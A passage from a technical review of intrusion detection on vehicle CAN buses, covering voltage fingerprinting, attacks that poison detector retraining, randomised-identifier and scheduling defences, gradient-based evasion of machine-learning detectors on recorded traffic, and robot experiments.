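In cars, the equal error rate averaged 0.8985 per cent but varied widely. The table gives the average and worst rates for the five ECUs that the researchers identified in a 2016 Nissan Sentra and the four in a 2011 Subaru Outback.

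| Recording | Average equal error rate | Worst ECU |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, 1 February | 0.13% | 0.34% |
| Nissan, 18 February | 1.49% | 3.76% |
| Nissan, 21 February | 0.12% | 0.53% |
| Nissan, 24 March | 0.57% | 2.38% |
| Subaru | 2.51% | 5.48% |

The Nissan ECU with the 3.76 per cent error rate on 18 February had a rate of 0.05 per cent three days later. The threshold that balanced its false acceptances and false rejections rose from 14.6 to 47.5 over those three days. A detector on the road could not choose a new threshold for each drive, so its error rates would probably be higher than those in the table. The researchers also had to infer which ECU sent each message, using Viden and the timing detector of Cho and Shin. Any mistakes by those two detectors would carry over into the results.

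The drives did not test the temperature correction, because the ECUs were hard to reach and nobody measured their temperature. Instead, Foruhandeh and colleagues used the bench results to calculate ECU temperatures from voltages recorded in the Nissan over five months. They got 45 to 52 °C, which is plausible for a running car, but the calculation would also have converted voltage drift from any other cause into a temperature.

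An attacker could exploit the correction by controlling its inputs. Foruhandeh and colleagues assume that the temperature readings are secure. If a transceiver's voltage falls by half a millivolt per degree, a reading 40 degrees too high would lower the expected voltage by 20 millivolts, about the difference between the two transceivers in the earlier circuit example. The experiments did not test this attack.

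It is also unclear whether the correction makes retraining unnecessary. In their security argument, the researchers say that only measurements of supply voltage and temperature adjust the detector. But their algorithm also updates an ECU's template with each message it accepts, which could let an attacker influence the template.

Foruhandeh and colleagues put the cost of a suitable measuring chip at less than ten dollars per bus. SIMPLE can also destroy a suspicious message before its transmission ends. This stops an attack immediately, but every false rejection then destroys a genuine message.

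### Measuring at two points

An attacker with purpose-built hardware can copy another ECU's voltage but cannot easily copy its position on the cable. *Two-Point Voltage Fingerprinting* proposes measuring the same message at two points, a and b, near the ends of the bus. If an ECU puts a voltage V on the wires, the readings are

V(a) = V × K / (A + K)

V(b) = V × L / (B + L)

where A and B are the resistances of the wire between the ECU and the two points, and K and L are the resistances beyond those points. Dividing one reading by the other gives

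V(a) / V(b) = (K / L) × (B + L) / (A + K)

V has cancelled out, so the ratio depends on where the ECU is and not on how strongly it drives the wires.

With illustrative values of 120 ohms each for K and L and 0.4 ohms for the whole wire, an ECU a quarter of the way along the wire has a ratio of 1.0017, and one three quarters of the way along has 0.9983. An impostor that raises its voltage by 50 millivolts does not change its ratio. But the two ratios differ by only a third of one per cent, or about 7 millivolts in a 2-volt signal, so the measurements must be precise and simultaneous. The actual detector calculates the ratio for every sample in a message, derives 40 features from these ratios and classifies them with a random forest.

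The abstract reports an overall F1 score above 99.4 per cent. That is true of the test bench, where ten Arduino boards averaged 99.8 per cent and the lowest score was 99.43. In an unnamed car, parked and moving, the scores ranged from 97.41 to 99.36 per cent, all below the figure in the abstract. Training also took about 12,000 messages in the car, compared with 3,600 on the bench. The paper's explanation is that a car's wiring branches like a tree, while the bench had a single straight cable.

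The researchers tested voltage imitation only on the bench. Board 5 sent about 600 messages in the name of each of boards 3, 7 and 8, with its voltage set to match theirs, and the detector still attributed the messages to board 5. In the ordinary bench test, most errors occurred between boards with consecutive numbers, which were probably next to each other on the cable. The imitation test was therefore less demanding than it appears, because it left out boards 4 and 6.

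Uneven heating could also make the method confuse ECUs that are close together. The method assumes that temperature affects the whole cable equally, but one end may be near a hot engine and the other in the boot. A copper wire's resistance rises by about 20 per cent when it warms by 50 degrees. In the example, if only the quarter of the wire between the first ECU and point a warmed by this much, the ECU would seem to have moved by 2.5 per cent of the cable's length. On a six-metre cable that is 15 centimetres, which matters only if another ECU is very close.

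Poisoning remains an open problem for this detector, because its designers assume that training takes place without an attacker, for example at the factory, and do not consider training during use. The second measuring point also needs more wiring, and Sagong and colleagues showed that an attacker who takes over a voltage detector can misuse its measuring wires.

CAN-LOC, the localisation system that Serag and colleagues cite, has a separate step for detecting wiring changes, such as an added device or a replaced ECU. This step uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal signals and reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly. Other neural networks estimate where the change is and continuously check which ECU sent each message. This design addresses an attacker who poisons retraining by connecting an extra ECU. It might well have detected the external computers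 in the DUET experiments, but an intruder who takes over factory-fitted ECUs leaves the wiring unchanged.

### Random identifiers during retraining

Bhatia and colleagues' own defence, Randomized Identifier Defense (RAID), tries to stop a second ECU from sending at the same time as the victim. A DUET overlap requires the attacker to send the same identifier as the victim. If the identifiers differ in even one bit, the normal contest for priority makes one ECU stop sending before the data begin. An ordinary identifier never changes, so the attacker only has to copy it.

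CAN also has an extended message format with a 29-bit identifier. During retraining, RAID makes every ECU switch to this format, keep its usual 11 bits and fill the other 18 at random. Receivers recognise the message by the first 11 bits and ignore the rest. An attacker who has to guess the random bits succeeds with one message in 2¹⁸, or 262,144. Scission learns from 200 messages per ECU, so the expected number of corrupted samples is

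200 / 262,144 ≈ 0.0008

At this rate, about one retraining session in 1,300 would contain a corrupted sample. Without RAID, between 120 and 174 of the 200 samples would be corrupted at the rates Bhatia and colleagues measured. They report that with RAID, DUET's success rate against Scission fell from at least 76 per cent to zero on the test bench and all three car buses. RAID's design does not need to be secret. It makes retraining obvious, but the calculation allows for an attacker who knows everything except the random bits.

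The longer format delays a message by 50 microseconds. Bhatia and colleagues estimated the effect on bus load by simulating it with recorded traffic. The load rose from 61 to 74 per cent on the busiest bus, from 35 to 42 per cent on another and from 34 to 41 per cent on the third. They cite an analysis in which messages still meet their deadlines at loads below 80 per cent. A bus that normally runs at 70 per cent with a similar mix of messages would reach about 85 per cent.

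The additional load lasts only as long as retraining, but an ECU that sends one message a second needs more than three minutes to supply 200. RAID also requires new software in every ECU, so it loses one of the main advantages of a detector, which is that it can be added without changes to the other ECUs.

Receivers ignore the random bits, so the bits do not prove who sent a message. An impostor could still send its own messages under the victim's 11 bits during retraining, and the detector would need another way to exclude them. Bhatia and colleagues present RAID as a more practical alternative to authentication codes. However, the codes show who sent a message, while RAID stops a second sender from transmitting at the same time, so a secure retraining period probably needs both.

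RAID's protection also depends on the type of attacker. An ordinary CAN controller has to choose its whole identifier before it starts to send, so an attacker using one must guess the random bits. Serag and colleagues' second type of attacker controls individual bits and can act in the middle of a message, after the random bits have appeared on the bus, so the chance of 1 in 262,144 no longer applies. Bhatia and colleagues evaluated RAID against DUET, which uses ordinary controllers, so their result does not cover this case. Random data in the training messages would help, because an attacker who sends a 0 while the victim sends a 1 destroys the message instead of distorting its voltage. But the detector would have to learn only from the random part, and Viden samples too slowly for that.

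### Unpredictable training messages

MAS, a defence by Lalouani and colleagues, randomises when training messages are sent and which ECU sends them. The detector learns from these separate messages instead of normal traffic. ECUs send them at low priority when the bus has spare capacity. All the ECUs run the same random number generator from the same starting value, or seed, so each can compute which one sends next without an announcement.

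For some of these messages, MAS makes two ECUs send at once, so the detector also learns the fingerprint of each pair. It can then recognise an attacker who joins a message that should have a single sender. A second sender is easy to see in the voltage, but a third is not. Ten ECUs form 45 pairs, so the detector has to learn 55 fingerprints instead of ten.

Lalouani and colleagues tested their detector on voltages recorded from five ECUs in Foruhandeh and colleagues' Nissan. It recognised single senders with 99 per cent accuracy. They constructed the signals of simultaneous senders in software, so they did not show that two real ECUs can reliably start a message together. In Bhatia and colleagues' cars, the attacker and its accomplice did so in 85 to 90 per cent of attempts.

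Of the defences in this section, only MAS was tested against a simulated attacker who tried to learn its schedule. This attacker knew that MAS was in use and trained a neural network on part of the past schedule to predict the next training message. The predictions were no better than guesses. A second network was given the times of the training messages and used to predict which ECU would send them, also with little success. From both results, Lalouani and colleagues estimated the chance of predicting a particular victim's training message at below 10 per cent.

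In Lalouani and colleagues' comparison, MAS also performs better than RAID. If the attacker can target half of the training messages, a detector with RAID identifies the attacker in 70 per cent of cases, while MAS is hardly affected. But the comparison lets the attacker hit between 20 and 80 per cent of RAID's training messages, even though RAID's random bits give an attacker with an ordinary controller only a 1 in 262,144 chance of hitting a given message. They also object that RAID changes the priority of messages, but the first 11 bits stay the same and still decide which of two different messages goes first.

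The seed is a more serious problem for MAS. Every ECU stores it, and DUET assumes that the attacker controls two of them. An attacker who reads the seed from either one can calculate the whole schedule instead of having to predict it. Lalouani and colleagues treat reverse engineering of the system as out of scope, even though their attacker can load new software onto a hacked ECU. RAID avoids this weakness because each ECU chooses its own random bits and no other ECU needs to know them in advance.

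## Experiments on recorded vehicle traffic

Researchers can use recorded bus traffic, rather than a car, to test a detector that learns from message contents. They change values in the recorded attack messages and count how many the detector still catches. This test does not show whether an ECU could have sent the altered messages or whether they would still do any harm.

*Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) tests five models that classify each message separately. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025) tests six models, most of which take a sequence of messages as input, against attackers with full, partial or no knowledge of the detector.

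Both studies extend earlier work. According to Hossain and Moriano, Zenden and colleagues (2023) attacked CAN detectors with a single-step method and studied transfer and adversarial training, while Aloraini and Javed (2024) altered normal messages to cause false alarms. *Investigating the Impact of Evasion Attacks Against Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cerracchio, Longari and colleagues, 2024) adapted multi-step methods from image recognition to sequences of CAN messages.

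### Changing a message along the gradient

Let x be the data bytes of a message, y its correct label (attack or normal) and L the model's error. The gradient ∇L gives the change in the error for a small change in each byte. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every byte by the same amount ε in the direction that increases the error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Suppose three bytes have the values 120, 64 and 0, the gradient is (0.3, −0.02, 0) and ε is 5. The altered bytes are 125, 59 and 0. The second byte changes by as much as the first, although its gradient is much smaller, because the formula uses only the gradient's sign. The third byte stays the same because its gradient is zero.

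The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x(t+1) = clip[x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y))], starting from x(0) = x

Here "clip" keeps every byte within ε of its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the same steps but starts from a random point within that range:

x(0) = x + r, with each component of r drawn at random between −ε and ε

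PGD can therefore change a message even where the gradient is zero.

Longari and colleagues used two variants of BIM. One takes smaller steps as it goes, and the other uses the gradient itself instead of only its sign, so important values change more. They also adapted DeepFool, which estimates the distance to the detector's threshold by assuming the score changes linearly, then changes the input just enough to cross it.

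### Keeping the message valid

Attack methods designed for images produce fractional values and treat all inputs alike, so they need extra rules to produce valid CAN messages. Hossain and Moriano keep the identifier and length fixed, round each byte to a whole number and limit it to between 0 and 255.

Longari and colleagues measure how often each bit changes in attack-free traffic and use this to separate physical values and on-off flags from constants, counters and checksums. Their detectors use only the physical values and flags. When a detector's input contains both genuine and false messages, they alter only the false ones, since an attacker cannot rewrite what other ECUs have sent. The experiments do not test whether an altered message would have correct counters and checksums, so a receiving ECU might reject a message that the detector accepts.

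A limit on each byte is also different from a limit on the physical quantity. Suppose two bytes together give the engine speed in steps of a quarter of a revolution per minute. Adding 5 to the lower byte raises the reported speed by 1.25 revolutions per minute, but adding 5 to the upper byte raises it by 320. If a byte holds an on-off flag, changing the byte by 1 can reverse the flag.

### Missed attacks in the ROAD data

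The ROAD data set contains more than three and a half hours of traffic from a vehicle on a dynamometer, a test stand on which the wheels turn while the car stays in place. Hossain and Moriano used recordings of six attacks. One, known as fuzzing, sends messages with random contents. The other five report false values for coolant temperature, speed, the reversing light (on in one attack, off in another) and a set of related signals. Attack messages make up 3.2 per cent of the 1.55 million messages.

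Four of the five models use decision trees, which classify a message through a series of yes-or-no questions about its bytes. The first is a single tree, random forest and extra trees combine the votes of many trees, and XGBoost builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The fifth model is a small neural network with four layers of 16 units. All five take only the eight data bytes as input, without the message's identifier or time.

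On unaltered test messages, the tree models missed about 11 per cent of the attack messages and flagged 0.2 per cent of the normal ones. The neural network missed 25 per cent and flagged 0.09 per cent. On the earlier example of a bus with 2,000 messages a second, the trees would raise about four false alarms a second and the network nearly two.

These figures probably overstate performance. Hossain and Moriano assigned messages to training and testing at random, and consecutive CAN messages are often nearly identical, so many test messages must have had a close copy in the training data.

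The researchers calculated the alterations on a neural network and then tested the altered messages on the tree models, which have no gradient. This is a transfer attack on the trees. The table shows the share of attack messages missed before and after PGD changed each byte by up to 5 units.

| Attack | Extra trees | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random contents | 0% → 0% | 0% → 33% | 2% → 4% |
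| False speed | 3% → 19% | 3% → 53% | 25% → 21% |
| Reversing light on | 2% → 50% | 2% → 93% | 11% → 46% |
| Reversing light off | 43% → 99.7% | 44% → 99.7% | 63% → 86% |
| False coolant temperature | 27 of 88 → 4 of 6 | 27 of 88 → 4 of 6 | 88 of 88 → 6 of 6 |

Hossain and Moriano conclude that gradient attacks fully compromise the neural network in some scenarios. They base this on the coolant attack, in which the network missed every altered message, though there were only six. But the network had already missed all 88 original messages, so the gradient attack could not have made detection worse.

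The sample shrank in other recordings too, apparently because the researchers discarded altered messages that broke the validity rules. Only about 6,400 of the 10,605 messages from the reversing-light-off attack remain in the "after" figures. For the attack on related signals, no altered message met the rules, so the absence of missed attacks does not show how well the models resist evasion.

FGSM and BIM had little effect. In the reversing-light-on recording, the single decision tree missed 273 attack messages before either method was applied and the same number afterwards, whether the limit on the change was 1 or 5 units. PGD raised the number to 8,936 with a limit of 1 and 14,433 with a limit of 5. Possibly the gradient was zero for most messages, so FGSM and BIM left them unchanged. This can happen when a network's confidence is so high that a small change in the input does not affect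 the output at all. PGD would still alter those messages because it starts with a random change.

The comparison between models fits this explanation. PGD often did more damage to the trees than to the neural network, although an adversarial example usually works best on the model it was made for. The trees may simply be sensitive to small random changes. A test with random noise of the same size would settle this, but Hossain and Moriano do not report one. If random noise is enough, the attacker needs no knowledge of the detector.

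All the false-value attacks in the study are fabrications, so a simple frequency monitor can detect them however well the attacker disguises their contents. The experiment therefore measures the weakness of a component that a manufacturer would be unlikely to use alone.

### Induced false alarms

Hossain and Moriano also altered normal messages to test whether the models would classify them as attacks. They describe the models as robust in this respect because only a small share of the altered messages raised an alarm. The highest rate was 1.8 per cent, for the neural network on the coolant recording, where false alarms rose from none to 746. For the single decision tree on the reversing-light-on recording, the rate rose from 0.4 to 1.4 per cent.

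These rates are low for a classifier but would still give a driver many alarms. If an attacker controls a message that appears 50 times a second, a rate of 1.8 per cent means almost one alarm a second, or more than 3,000 an hour. Aloraini and Javed had already found that altered messages could reliably cause false alarms in several models.

These alarms are arguably correct, because someone has tampered with the message. An attacker who wants alarms can get them far more easily by sending an absurd value. Small changes make sense mainly for an attacker who wants the car to behave normally while the warnings continue, so that a mechanic finds nothing wrong and eventually switches the detector off. They also matter if the detector blocks suspicious messages, because the attacker might then get it to block a message whose contents are almost correct.

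### How much the attacker's knowledge matters

Longari and colleagues used six detectors that learn only from normal traffic. Two are autoencoders, which raise an alarm when they reconstruct a message badly. The simpler one examines each message separately. The other, CANdito, reconstructs a window of 40 messages and is the most complex of the six. The remaining four detectors predict the next message from the previous 39 and compare the prediction with the message that arrives.

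The researchers' main data set, ReCAN, provided over two hours of city and motorway driving in an Alfa Romeo Giulia. It contains no attacks, so they inserted their own into the traffic of 12 identifiers. Most of these attacks replace the contents of 25 consecutive genuine messages but keep their timing, as in a masquerade. The false contents are random, copied from an earlier moment, or moved gradually to a random value or to zero. Another attack adds copied messages to the normal traffic.

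The white-box attacker has the detector. The grey-box attacker has only the detector's training data and prepares the attack on a substitute model. The black-box attacker also uses a substitute, but trains it on other data. The table gives the fall in the detection rate in percentage points, averaged over all detectors, all attacks and both of the study's data sets.

| Method | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
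|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, shrinking steps | 7.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| BIM, following the gradient | 20.1 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| DeepFool | 30.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

Access to the model helps an attacker greatly, but access to its training data gives almost no advantage over other recordings. A manufacturer therefore gains more by protecting the model than by keeping its training data secret. However, the black-box attacker in this study had an easy task, because the researchers simulated the lack of training data by splitting each data set in two, and both halves came from the same car. A real attacker might have to train the substitute on recordings from another car of the same model, with a different driver and perhaps different software.

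The largest drops in detection rate on ReCAN also came from an attack that large changes do not spoil, because its messages have random contents and no particular effect to preserve. DeepFool reduced one predictor's detection rate for this attack from 89 to 29 per cent, but on average it changed the most altered value in each message by 79 per cent of its possible range.

Gradually changing a value to a random one is a more realistic attack. Against the same predictor, the white-box attacker lowered the detection rate from 63 to 17 per cent, and the best black-box attempt lowered it to 46 per cent. The detector was weak even before the attacker tried to evade it, since fewer than a third of its alarms on gradual changes were correct in the test data.

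Some results for the gradual change to zero look doubtful. With one BIM variant, the black-box and white-box attackers both lowered the predictor's detection rate by 35 points. For a random target value, the same variant lowered it by 13 points in the black-box case and 46 in the white-box case. The study's largest black-box drop on ReCAN, 43 points, also comes from the gradual change to zero. In some grey-box tests of this attack, the detection rate rose by more than 16 points although the average change to the messages rounded to zero. The "before" and "after" tests may not have used the same attacks, so these figures deserve less weight.

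Altering an attack can make it easier to detect. The simple autoencoder cannot recognise copied messages because each one is genuine in itself. After the attacker altered the added copies with a substitute model, some were no longer normal, and the autoencoder detected up to 7 per cent of them.

### Transfer between detectors

Cerracchio and colleagues found that a white-box attack, which uses full knowledge of the model, can do worse against a complex model than an attack prepared on a simpler substitute, because the search for an evasive message progresses slowly on the complex model.

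CANdito showed the same pattern in the later study. When the attacker added copied messages, a white-box attack lowered CANdito's detection rate by at most 14 points, but messages prepared on some of the simpler predictors lowered it by 21. For the gradual change to a random value, the figures were 12 and 16 points. The attacks prepared on simpler models changed the messages much more, which may be why they worked. When the attacker replaced genuine messages with copied ones, the white-box attack lowered the rate more, by 24 points compared with 9.

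CANdito was the hardest detector to evade on average and the worst substitute for developing attacks on other detectors. Its average detection rate under attack was about 72 per cent in both the grey-box and black-box tests, compared with 62 to 64 per cent for the predictors. This gives designers some reason to choose a complex model, but part of CANdito's advantage was there before the attack, and its resistance to white-box attacks may reflect a poor search method that missed evasive messages a better one could find.

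### When the disguise cancels the attack

Longari and colleagues plotted the genuine signal, the original attack and the altered attack together to see whether altered attacks kept their effect. In some cases the altered signal escaped detection and still reached the false values the attacker wanted. In others the search moved the signal so close to its genuine value that the result was almost the same as no attack.

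This happened repeatedly when the attack changed one value gradually and copied the rest of the message from earlier traffic. The gradient reflects how the values in a message relate to each other, so the search pushes the false value back towards one that fits the rest. The detector then accepts the message, but the car receives nearly correct data.

The study gives examples of each outcome but does not count them. When a detection rate falls from 63 to 17 per cent, some of the messages that escape detection are harmless, so missing them does not matter to the driver, but their number is unknown.

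Hossain and Moriano state that they do not claim to preserve the meaning of an altered message. This matters most for the two reversing-light attacks, where the models missed the most messages. The false information may be a single flag, and changing its byte by up to 5 units can switch the flag back. A test would have to decode the altered message and check whether it still reports the wrong state of the light.

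Longari and colleagues call the lack of a test vehicle the most significant limitation of their study, because recorded traffic does not change in response to false messages. In a real car, the response could make an attack easier to detect by adding contradictions to the data, or harder to detect if other ECUs adopt the false value and report data consistent with it.

### Preparing the attack in advance

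The search may need up to 50 attempts for one message, and each attempt recalculates the model's score and gradient. Longari and colleagues considered this poorly suited to the speed of a CAN bus. They tested whether an attacker could instead prepare a complete sequence in advance and use it when the traffic looks similar.

The researchers took sequences that had escaped detection entirely and looked for other places in the recording where the same sequences would escape. This worked well for only two of the 12 identifiers, both with values that change very slowly. One sequence had nearly 1,800 possible places, and 95 per cent of attempts succeeded where the preceding traffic matched for longer. The other ten identifiers offered few places, and many sequences had none.

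The successful cases needed an average of about 38 matching messages before the attack, and the predictors use the previous 39 messages as input. The prepared sequence therefore worked mainly when the detector's input was almost the same as in the original calculation. For a message sent every 10 milliseconds, nearly 0.4 seconds of traffic must repeat an earlier moment. Such repetition is common for a slowly changing value but rare for engine speed in city traffic.

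The researchers left out CANdito because too few sequences had escaped it completely. They also left out the simple autoencoder, which ignores the order of messages. Such a detector gives no protection against attacks prepared in advance, since a message that escapes it once will escape it every time. The same applies to all five models in Hossain and Moriano's study.

### Why data sets give different answers

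The studies used five data sets, and the detectors' performance varied widely even before the attacks were disguised. In *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani used the last two data sets to test a defence for tree ensembles.

| Data set | Recording | Attacks used | Attack messages detected before alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
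| ROAD | Real vehicle on a dynamometer | Random contents; false values alongside genuine messages | 75–89% |
| ReCAN | Alfa Romeo Giulia on the road | Inserted afterwards by software | 0–98%, depending on attack and detector |
| Car-Hacking | Real vehicle, attacked through the diagnostic port | False engine speed and gear | 100% |
| CICIoV2024 | 2019 Ford | False values; flooding | 100% |
| HCRL CAN-FD | 2021 Genesis G80 | Flooding; random contents; malfunction | 100% |

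CAN FD is a newer version of CAN with longer messages and higher speeds.

The attacks in Car-Hacking were carried out on a real car, but they are simpler than the synthetic ones. Longari and colleagues explain that the people who recorded them had to keep the vehicle safe, so the attacks were predictable and targeted only certain identifiers. The signals were also almost constant. All six detectors, including the simple autoencoder that missed nearly all copied messages in ReCAN, caught every attack message in Car-Hacking.

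Detectors with perfect detection rates could still be easy to evade. Both BIM variants failed completely on Car-Hacking, but DeepFool, with the simple autoencoder as the substitute, lowered the detection rate for false engine speed from 100 to 15 per cent for five of the six detectors. On average, the change to the messages rounded to zero. Many attack messages must therefore have been close to the detectors' thresholds, which could not be seen from the original detection rate of 100 per cent. In the black-box test, the substitute worked for only one of the two attacks, and the paper's tables and text are inconsistent about which one.

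The attack-free recording in Car-Hacking also differs from the attack recordings in ways unrelated to the attacks, and a detector trained on it could raise alarms because of those differences. Longari and colleagues avoided this problem by training on the unattacked parts of the attack recordings.

The type of learning also affects how much a message has to change. Hossain and Moriano trained their models on labelled examples of the same attacks used to test them. If an attack repeats a few fixed byte values, such a model can learn those exact values, and a change of 5 units, or 2 per cent of a byte's range, may be enough to take a message outside the learned pattern. Longari and colleagues trained their detectors only on normal traffic, so a false message had to be close to normal to escape detection. For the gradual change to a random value, the more effective BIM variant altered values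 by 12 to 13 per cent of their range on average when it used the predictors. A detector trained only on normal traffic is therefore likely to limit the attacker's choice of false values more, although such detectors also raised many false alarms in these tests.

None of the results so far gives a success rate for cars in general. Hossain and Moriano chose ROAD because it has a wider variety of attacks than Car-Hacking, but the attacks they took from it came from one vehicle. ReCAN has more subtle attacks, but it includes no proof that an ECU could have carried them out.

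### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to generate adversarial examples and add them to the training data, labelled as attacks. Longari and colleagues cite an experiment by Li, Lin and Xiong (2021) on an in-vehicle Ethernet network, where FGSM and BIM reduced a detector's recall to as low as 2 per cent. Retraining with adversarial examples brought recall back close to its original 98 per cent. This result does not show how well the detector would handle an attack method left out of the retraining.

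Adversarial training can also increase a detector's false alarms. An adversarial example is an attack message that the model classifies as normal, so training the model to label it as an attack moves the decision boundary closer to normal traffic. The detector may then flag some genuine messages as attacks. Longari and colleagues warn that the additional false alarms could make a detector practically unusable in a car.

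Their plots suggest that the damage would be greatest when the search has moved a false speed back to almost the true speed, because the adversarial example is then nearly identical to a genuine message. Using that example in training with the label "attack" trains the detector to flag normal driving. A designer would need to remove such examples first, which requires knowing what the bytes mean and whether the altered message would still do harm.

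The method also needs a model that learns from labelled attacks. CANdito and the predictors learn only from normal traffic, so they have no attack class to which adversarial examples could be added. As an alternative, Longari and colleagues mention smoothing the input or rounding it more coarsely, which could remove small alterations. But if the designer discards too much detail, an attacker can hide a false value in the discarded part.

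### Choosing the trees

In the ROAD experiment, extra trees resisted PGD better than the other tree models. It missed half of the altered messages in the reversing-light-on attack, while the others missed at least 92 per cent. It also caught all altered messages with random contents, whereas random forest missed a third of them and XGBoost missed half.

The way extra trees chooses the tests in its trees may explain this. Each test compares a byte with a cut-off, such as "is byte 3 above 200?". Random forest searches for the best cut-off, so many of its trees may choose nearly the same one, and a change of 5 units can then move a message past all of those cut-offs at once. Extra trees draws cut-offs at random and then chooses among them, which spreads them out, so the same change alters fewer votes.

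On unaltered messages, extra trees made about as many errors as the other tree models. But their advantage on altered messages disappeared in the reversing-light-off attack, where all four tree models missed at least 95 per cent of the altered messages. Extra trees had already missed 43 per cent of the unaltered ones. Genuine and false messages in this attack probably often have the same bytes, in which case no set of cut-offs can separate them.

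Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani describe two other methods, both by Vos and Verwer. One trains the trees from the start to withstand alterations, and the other changes the answers stored in the leaves of finished trees. Both require a new or modified detector, whereas Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani leave the detector unchanged and add a second one to monitor it.

### Detecting evasion from the leaves

A decision tree sorts each message into one of its leaves, where the tree's answer is stored. An ensemble of 254 trees therefore produces a list of 254 leaves for each message. An adversarial example may get the answer the attacker wants, but often through a combination of leaves that ordinary messages rarely produce.

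Devos and colleagues (2023) had used this to detect evasion. Their method, OC-Score, stores the leaf lists of all correctly classified training messages and compares each new list with them. The distance between two lists is the number of trees in which they differ:

h(u, v) = number of positions i where u(i) ≠ v(i)

Suppose there are four trees and a stored message reached leaves 3, 8, 2 and 5. A new message that reaches 3, 8, 2 and 6 has a distance of 1, while one that reaches 3, 1, 7 and 6 has a distance of 3. If the closest stored list is far away, the method reports a likely evasion, whether the message is a disguised attack or a normal message altered to cause a false alarm.

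Searching all the stored lists is slow. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani measured an average of 6.3 milliseconds per message on one data set and 31.5 on the other, whereas a CAN bus at its highest speed can deliver a message every 0.112 milliseconds. Their own system, Maverick, replaces the search with an autoencoder trained on the stored lists. If the autoencoder reconstructs a new list badly, Maverick treats the message as a likely evasion. This check took 0.074 and 0.056 milliseconds on the two data sets, 85 and 563 times faster than the search.

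The tests used a random forest for CICIoV2024 and XGBoost for the CAN FD data. A tool that normally checks tree models for errors generated the adversarial examples on a substitute model. When tested on equal numbers of altered and unaltered messages, Maverick was 100 per cent accurate for CICIoV2024 and 99.9 per cent accurate for the CAN FD data. It also identified the original type of attack behind a disguised message in 93 and 100 per cent of cases, respectively.

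Before Maverick was added, both detectors classified unaltered messages with an accuracy of 1.000. The normal and attack messages in these data sets are evidently easy to separate, which may make the leaf lists of altered messages stand out more. On ROAD, where tree models miss one attack message in nine, ordinary messages probably produce more varied leaf lists. The false alarm rate on the CAN FD data averaged 0.1 per cent, the same rate that produced two false alarms a second in the earlier example.

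Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani compared speeds on a laptop with an Intel Core i7 processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. An ECU has far less processing power and memory, and they acknowledge that the autoencoder needs a fair amount of memory. They suggest dividing it into several smaller autoencoders. Training took between 21 and 199 minutes, which matters less because it happens before the car uses the system, but drift or a new type of attack requires retraining.

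The mathematical proof also does not fully support the claim that the two methods are equivalent. It shows that a modified error measure ranks messages the same way as the number of differing leaves when both compare a message with the closest stored list. Maverick instead compares the message with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which may not be the closest list. The evidence that the two methods perform alike therefore comes from the experiments.

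Some of the altered attacks may no longer have been attacks. For the flooding attack in CICIoV2024, the method could change the identifier as well as the data. A higher identifier would lower the flood's priority and so weaken it.

The adversarial examples were also made to deceive the tree ensemble alone. An attacker who knew about Maverick could look for messages that get the desired answer through a common combination of leaves. This would be harder because each message has to satisfy two models at once, but Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani did not test how much harder. They also warn that an attacker could poison the stored lists during training, so that unusual combinations seem normal. They propose verifying where the training data came from, which is easier for a manufacturer's original recordings than for data collected later from cars on the road.

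## Experiments with robots, drones and simulated platoons

Recorded traffic can show that a detector would accept a false message, but not how the vehicle would then move. Researchers therefore attack small robots, drones and simulated vehicles. The detectors in these experiments mostly monitor speed, orientation, vibration or power use, and some do not use network traffic.

### Power, vibration and network traffic on a small robot

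In *Decision Tree-based Detection of Denial of Service and Command Injection attacks* (2015), Vuong, Loukas and colleagues tested a four-wheeled robot that an operator drives by cable or Wi-Fi. They recorded four features of the robot's computer (incoming traffic, outgoing traffic, processor use and the rate of writing to disk) and four physical features (wheel speed, chassis vibration, power consumption and electric current).

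One attack flooded the robot with network traffic, which can delay or block the operator's commands. The other sent "stop" or "turn left" commands while the operator was telling the robot to drive forward. The researchers trained a decision tree on labelled data from both attacks and compared three sets of features.

| Features | False alarm rate | Attack data missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
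| All eight | 4.6% | 8.8% | 93.8% |
| Network and computer only | 25.9% | 3.5% | 82.8% |
| Physical only | 50.2% | 12.6% | 64.4% |

Adding the physical features cut false alarms by more than 80 per cent but more than doubled the share of missed attack data. On their own, these features were nearly useless, probably because the robot also stopped and started in normal operation, and a halt draws much the same current whether or not an attack caused it. The tree with all eight features used mainly incoming traffic, current and power. It did not use vibration, although the researchers could see the chassis shake during some attacks.

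These scores are probably too high. The data set has 50 points per second, but six of the eight features were measured only once a second, and interpolation filled the gaps. Vuong and colleagues drew their training points at random from two of the five recordings, and about half of the test points came from the same two recordings. Most of those test points were within a few hundredths of a second of a training point.

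In *Performance evaluation of cyber-physical intrusion detection on a robotic vehicle*, Vuong, Loukas and Gan (2015) added two kinds of malware, trained a separate decision tree for each attack, and held out a fifth of the data for a final test. With all eight features, the tree for flooding was 99.8 per cent accurate on randomly chosen test points but only 66.7 per cent on the held-out data. The table gives results for the held-out data, without and with the physical features.

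| Attack | Visible effect on the robot | Accuracy | Attack data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | Irregular stops | 90.5% → 66.7% | 7.3% → 41.4% |
| False commands | Regular jittering | 72.8% → 82.0% | 22.3% → 5.7% |
| Malware that delays the network | Frequent, regular stops | 79.7% → 80.9% | 19.0% → 11.3% |
| Malware that occupies the processor | None | 85.3% → 85.2% | 6.8% → 26.2% |

With the physical features, the decision tree missed fewer attacks when the attack had a regular physical effect. When the effect was irregular or absent, the tree missed far more attacks than it did without them, perhaps because it had learned physical patterns from the training data that did not recur.

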